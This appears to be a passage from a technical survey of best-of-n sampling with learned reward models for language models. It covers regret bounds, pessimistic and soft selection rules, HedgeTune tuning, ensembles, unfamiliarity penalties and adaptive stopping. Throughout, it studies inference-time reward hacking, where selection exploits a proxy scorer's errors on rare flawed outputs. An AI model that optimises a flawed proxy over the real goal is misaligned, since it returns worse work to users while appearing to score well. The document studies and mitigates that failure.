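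Both analyses explain how coverage can approach 100% on a problem while selected accuracy falls to zero, but their predictions for the same problem often differ. In the example with $p$ = 0.2, if no single wrong answer appeared more than 10% of the time, voting over 10,000 candidates would almost always be right, while the graded scorer would be right 3% of the time. If one wrong answer appeared half the time, voting would fail, but a scorer that gave its highest scores to correct answers would still succeed.

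Bay and Yearick's advice to stop after a few dozen samples therefore applies to voting, not to best-of-n with a learned scorer. On solutions from the collection they analysed, accuracy with the Skywork model rose by six points between 32 and 8,192 candidates, and accuracy with the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues kept improving up to 400. The number of candidates worth drawing depends on how the scorer ranks its highest-scoring answers, and neither the effective number of samples nor the frequency of each answer measures that.

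## When best-of-n is optimal and how to limit its errors

When a scorer's highest scores are unreliable, a developer can draw fewer candidates, improve the scorer, or stop always returning the top-scoring candidate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that another selection rule can have a stronger guarantee than best-of-n, even when the developer tunes n to the size of the scorer's errors. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block replied in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal if the aim is to win comparisons. The papers differ more in what they measure than in their mathematics.

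### Coverage and reward-model error

Huang and colleagues consider one input at a time. Let $g(y)$ be the gold reward of an output and $r(y)$ its proxy reward, both between 0 and $R$. The reward model's error is its mean squared error on the base model's own outputs:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(r(y)-g(y))^2\big]$$

They compare each selection method with a *comparator*, which is any distribution $\pi$ of outputs that one would like to match. The *regret* is the comparator's average gold reward minus the method's. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its coverage coefficient:

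$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient is the comparator's probability of an output divided by the base model's, averaged over the comparator's outputs. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the base model is correct 20% of the time and the comparator returns only the base model's correct answers, the coefficient is 5.

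The two quantities together limit how misleading the scorer can be after selection. For any distribution $q$ of selected outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q|r-g| = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\frac{q}{p}\,|r-g|\Big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(q)}$$

Best-of-n makes each output at most n times as likely, so its coefficient is at most n and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. When all scores are distinct, the coefficient is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about n/2. A scorer with a typical error of 0.02 on ordinary outputs could then be wrong by up to 0.11 on average for the outputs that best-of-64 returns.

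Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{R\,C(\pi)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

provided n is somewhat larger than $C(\pi)$. The first term covers good outputs that n draws may miss, and the second covers the scorer's errors. The best n for this bound grows as $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $(RC\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Halving the scorer's error halves this limit but lowers the best-of-n bound by only 37%.

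### How a large n fails

One of their proofs uses a base model with three possible outputs. Here is the construction for n = 100, a typical error of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 10.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.78 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |

Best-of-n returns the good output if it appears among the candidates and the flawed one does not, which has probability $0.995^n - 0.895^n$.

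| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good output returned | 10% | 34% | 62% | 82% | 61% | 1% |

The proof sets the flawed output's probability to 1/(2n), so the n draws include it at least 39% of the time. For a fixed mean squared error, a rarer flaw can be larger, so the possible loss grows with n until it reaches the full range of rewards.

A well-chosen n works reasonably well here. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can have a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, using an example with infinitely many possible outputs. The base model writes the $i$-th output with probability $3/4^i$, and the comparator returns it with probability of about $1/2^i$. The comparator therefore returns outputs beyond the tenth about once in 1,000 times, while the base model writes them about once in a million. Best-of-n needs about 1,000 draws to match the comparator's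 frequency, and that many draws also expose it to more scoring errors.

For every n, there is a problem of this kind on which best-of-n does badly. Because the problem changes with n, the result shows only that no choice of n based on $\varepsilon$ and $C$ alone is safe. It does not show that best-of-n would fail if a developer could use gold rewards to tune n for each problem.

The difficulty disappears when the comparator's probability for any output is at most a fixed multiple of the base model's. The chance of missing good outputs then falls exponentially with n, and tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. For problems with right and wrong answers, this condition holds if the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers.

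### The pessimistic rule

The remedy of Huang and colleagues penalises the coverage coefficient directly. It seeks the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C(q)-1\big)$$

The penalty is a *chi-squared divergence*, and $\beta$ is again the price of moving away from the base model. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

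$$q(y) = p(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

An output's weight rises in proportion to its score above a cut-off, whereas in the tilted policy it rises exponentially with the score. With $\beta$ = 0.03 in the three-output example, the cut-off is 0.50. The good output becomes 9.2 times as likely and the flawed one 16.6 times as likely, so the rule returns the good output 92% of the time. This share does not fall as n grows.

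To apply the rule, the system draws n outputs and finds the $\lambda$ that makes their weights average one. It then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This takes on the order of $R/\beta$ draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, it takes tens of draws, while the same procedure for the tilted policy could need tens of thousands.

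With $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which matches the limit for any method. The guarantee holds for every larger n. Setting $\beta$ this way requires $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer rarely knows for a new prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule with four reward models and 20,000 responses to each problem. The table shows how much selection changed Mistral 7B's accuracy, as a percentage of its accuracy with one response. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates.

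| | OpenAssistant (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | +4 | +25 | +57 | +53 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −12 | +22 | +58 | +64 |
| MATH, pessimistic | +10 | +46 | +130 | +91 |
| MATH, best-of-n | −20 | +47 | +133 | +102 |

The pessimistic rule avoids the damage done by the weakest reward model but loses about ten points with ArmoRM, where caution was unnecessary. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ in each case but kept n at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is tuned too, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers. A small test on open-ended requests was too noisy to show which method was better.

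### Counting wins instead of reward

Sriraman and Block object that nobody observes a numerical gold reward for open-ended answers, only preferences between pairs of them. Doubling all of a scorer's scores also changes its squared error, even though best-of-n still returns the same candidate. Sriraman and Block therefore measure performance by the win rate and the scorer's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is how often the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two outputs from the base model is better. A disagreement counts half if one of the rewards rates the two outputs as tied.

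For coverage, they use the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi) = \sum_y \max\{0,\ \pi(y) - M\,p(y)\}$$

If the base model gives a good answer 20% of the time and the comparator always gives it, this is 0.4 for M = 3 and zero for M = 5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a win-rate regret of at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n(\pi)$$

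Provably, no method can guarantee less than the smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi)$ over all M, so well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The reversal comes from the choice of objective. Suppose that 99% of outputs have gold rewards of at most 0.1, the next 0.5% have 0.2, and the top 0.5% have 1. A scorer ranks everything correctly except that it places the 0.2 group above the top group. With a large n, best-of-n gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 1, but its win rate falls only from 99.75% to 99.25%, because both groups beat nearly everything else. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues relies on rare outputs with high rewards, which hardly affect a win rate.

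Sriraman and Block also changed the measure of error, and the two changes belong together. The scorer in the example is wrong about only one pair in 20,000, so a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward. When answers are either right or wrong, the two objectives are equivalent and both papers support tuned best-of-n. The dispute matters for tasks like creative writing, where an excellent output may be worth far more than a good one. Someone who needs one outstanding story has reason to care about average reward, if a reward model can measure such differences.

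Under the win-rate objective, the pessimistic rule's regret can be arbitrarily many times larger than the best attainable regret. The rule depends on the sizes of the scores, while the win rate depends only on their order.

Best-of-n still declines when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning one at random from the best N/M. With 1,000 outputs and M = 50, the system picks from the top 20. As N grows, this approaches the earlier threshold rule with a pass rate of 1/M, and its regret is of order

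$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi) + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. In the three-output example, choosing from the top 10% returns the good output 95% of the time, but choosing from the top 1% returns it only half the time. Setting M too large therefore causes the same harm as drawing too many candidates in ordinary best-of-n. The rule needs no extra model and little extra computation, but someone must still choose M, and drawing many more than M outputs helps little. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common. Their evidence is theoretical, and the guarantee weakens if the opponent is a stronger model whose answers the base model rarely produces.

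### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n is the resampling rule used with residual energy-based models, with $\beta$ as its temperature. It needs no gold rewards to run and adds negligible computation.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for any rewards, the tilted policy's divergence from the distribution of returned outputs is at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{n}\right)$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by their mean. In the three-output example with $\beta$ = 0.15, $v^2$ is about 11, so the divergence is at most 0.11 nats with 100 candidates and 0.011 with 1,000. The paper also shows that no faster rate than 1/n holds in general.

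For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound limits the divergence to 0.1 nats at temperatures down to 0.27 with 100 candidates and down to 0.12 with 10,000. Using 100 times as many candidates therefore lowers the minimum temperature by only a little more than half.

Convergence to a fixed target limits the effect of n but does not guarantee good outputs, because the target still depends on the proxy reward. In the three-output example, the tilted policy returns the good output at most 79% of the time at any temperature, less often than best-of-30 does, because its exponential weights give the flawed output too much probability.

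### Tuning to the peak

If a sample of outputs with gold rewards is available, a developer can look for the setting at which quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, automate this with a method called HedgeTune. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile $u$ and estimates the average gold reward $g(u)$ at that percentile. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

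$$G(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

and HedgeTune finds the n at which its derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Suppose $g(u) = u - \tfrac12 u^{50}$, so that quality rises with the score over most of the range but falls sharply near the top. The expected gold reward is then $G(n) = n/(n+1) - \tfrac12 n/(n+50)$, which peaks at about n = 11. It is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.83 at the peak and 0.52 for 1,000 candidates.

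HedgeTune lowers the temperature of soft best-of-n until the proxy percentile and gold reward of the returned outputs have zero covariance. At that point, outputs with higher proxy scores no longer tend to be better.

Under best-of-n, the expected gold reward can have more than one peak as n increases, contrary to a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one peak or trough for any bounded gold reward. Suppose that outputs between the 40th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are good, as are those between the 99th and 99.9th, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good output 69% of the time for n = 3, 27% for n = 25 and 70% for n = 250, so there are two peaks. The expected reward does have a single peak under best-of-n if the gold reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. Real reward models may not meet this condition, so evaluating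 $G$ over a range of n is safer than relying on the first solution that HedgeTune finds.

They also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. When proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson improves the trade-off between KL divergence and proxy reward but does not remove overoptimisation, and $\mu$ needs tuning just as n does.

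In a controlled test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy matched the gold reward except among the top 5% of scores, where the relationship was reversed. From about 50 candidates onwards, soft best-of-n with the right temperature achieved about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n. A second experiment used small reward models, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences labelled by a larger one, to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the gold reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak and stayed there. When higher proxy scores went with lower gold reward throughout, ignoring the proxy worked best.

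Calibration needs gold rewards from people, a stronger judge, or a reward model too large for daily use. A developer calibrates once, but must do it again after changing the base model or the scorer.

### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and selects the one with the highest average or highest minimum score. It needs no gold rewards, but scoring with k models takes about k times the computation of scoring with one. An ensemble works to the extent that its models make different mistakes.

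Suppose that each of five models badly overrates one output in 1,000. With a single model, a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such output. If the five models' mistakes were independent, all five would almost never overrate the same output, so ranking candidates by the lowest of their five scores would nearly eliminate the problem. But if all five share half of their mistakes, they still all overrate one output in 2,000, and a set of 1,000 candidates has a 39% chance of including at least one.

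Khalaf and colleagues describe ensembles as one of several remedies for reward hacking with varying success. Ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it, according to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Huang and colleagues cite. The rank averaging that Kovacs and colleagues used in translation is also a form of ensemble.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

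Another remedy is to lower the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar, since reward models are least reliable there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network, which learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. They train it on ordinary responses from the base model. It should predict the representation well for similar responses and badly for strange ones, so its squared error $a(y)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system returns the candidate with the highest value of

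$$r(y) - \lambda\,a(y)$$

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use the same kind of error as a reward for exploring new situations. This method uses it as a penalty instead. Training the predictor requires prompts and samples but no quality labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward, and a developer has to choose $\lambda$.

Yu and colleagues tested it on responses from Llama 3.2 3B with the OpenAssistant reward model, the weakest of the four above. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K responses. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

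| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. The gain was 3.3 points between the two peaks, which is the fairer comparison because a developer could also choose a good n for the reward model.

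On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with reward. Part of the benefit may therefore come from favouring typical answers, as majority voting does, rather than from correcting the reward model. The result also depends on which features are predicted. Predicting the output of a random network gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, while predicting the reward model's own features gave 81.0% with the best weighting.

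Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared penalty too conservative because it treats all departures from the base model alike. Their penalty has a related weakness on open-ended tasks, where an unusually good answer may also look unfamiliar. They prove that their method improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under strong assumptions.

### Choosing n for each prompt

Even with a perfect scorer, a fixed n wastes computation on prompts where an early candidate is already good. Suppose the best candidate so far is at percentile $u$ of the scores that the base model would produce for this prompt. The expected improvement in percentile from $k$ more candidates is

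$$\int_u^1 (1-t^k)\,dt = (1-u) - \frac{1-u^{k+1}}{k+1}$$

For $k$ = 1, this equals $(1-u)^2/2$. If each candidate carries a penalty of $c$ on the same scale, a system that draws one candidate at a time should stop once $u$ reaches $1-\sqrt{2c}$. With $c$ = 0.001, the threshold is the 95.5th percentile, which takes about 22 draws on average to reach.

Drawing responses one at a time makes the user wait longer than generating them in parallel. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore allows at most two batches. After the first, the method compares the expected improvement from a second batch with the cost of generating it and the time it will probably take. A slow first batch suggests a busy server or long responses, so the second will probably be slow too.

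For example, suppose the penalty is 0.001 for each response and 0.005 for each second. If the best response in the first batch is at the 90th percentile, generating eight more would improve on it by 0.032 on average. The penalty for those eight would be 0.018 if they took two seconds and 0.038 if they took six, so the method should continue only if they take two. If the best response is at the 98th percentile, the expected improvement is 0.0015, and stopping is better at either speed.

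The best of eight responses is at the 89th percentile on average for every prompt, but its true percentile for a given prompt is unknown. The method therefore also uses the scores themselves, with a regression trained on other prompts to estimate how likely a better response is.

In simulations on a preference benchmark, Jacobson and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-n with a lower combined total of responses and time. Accounting for latency reduced this total at least as much as using a fixed threshold. The advantage was larger when latency varied widely, when it grew with batch size, and when the first batch's latency predicted the second's well.

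Other methods suit offline work better. Damani and colleagues train a model to predict how much each prompt will benefit from more samples, and divide a fixed budget among many prompts accordingly. The model needs retraining for each new domain or base model. AdaBoN avoids that training by using a first batch of scores to allocate the rest of the budget, but for a single prompt it always uses the whole budget and takes about twice as long as best-of-n.

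All these stopping rules treat a high proxy score as evidence of a good response. If the scorer overrates an early candidate, the system stops and returns it, so these rules save computation but don't correct the scorer's errors. Yano and colleagues' stopping test instead checks for signs that wrong answers will be selected as n grows.
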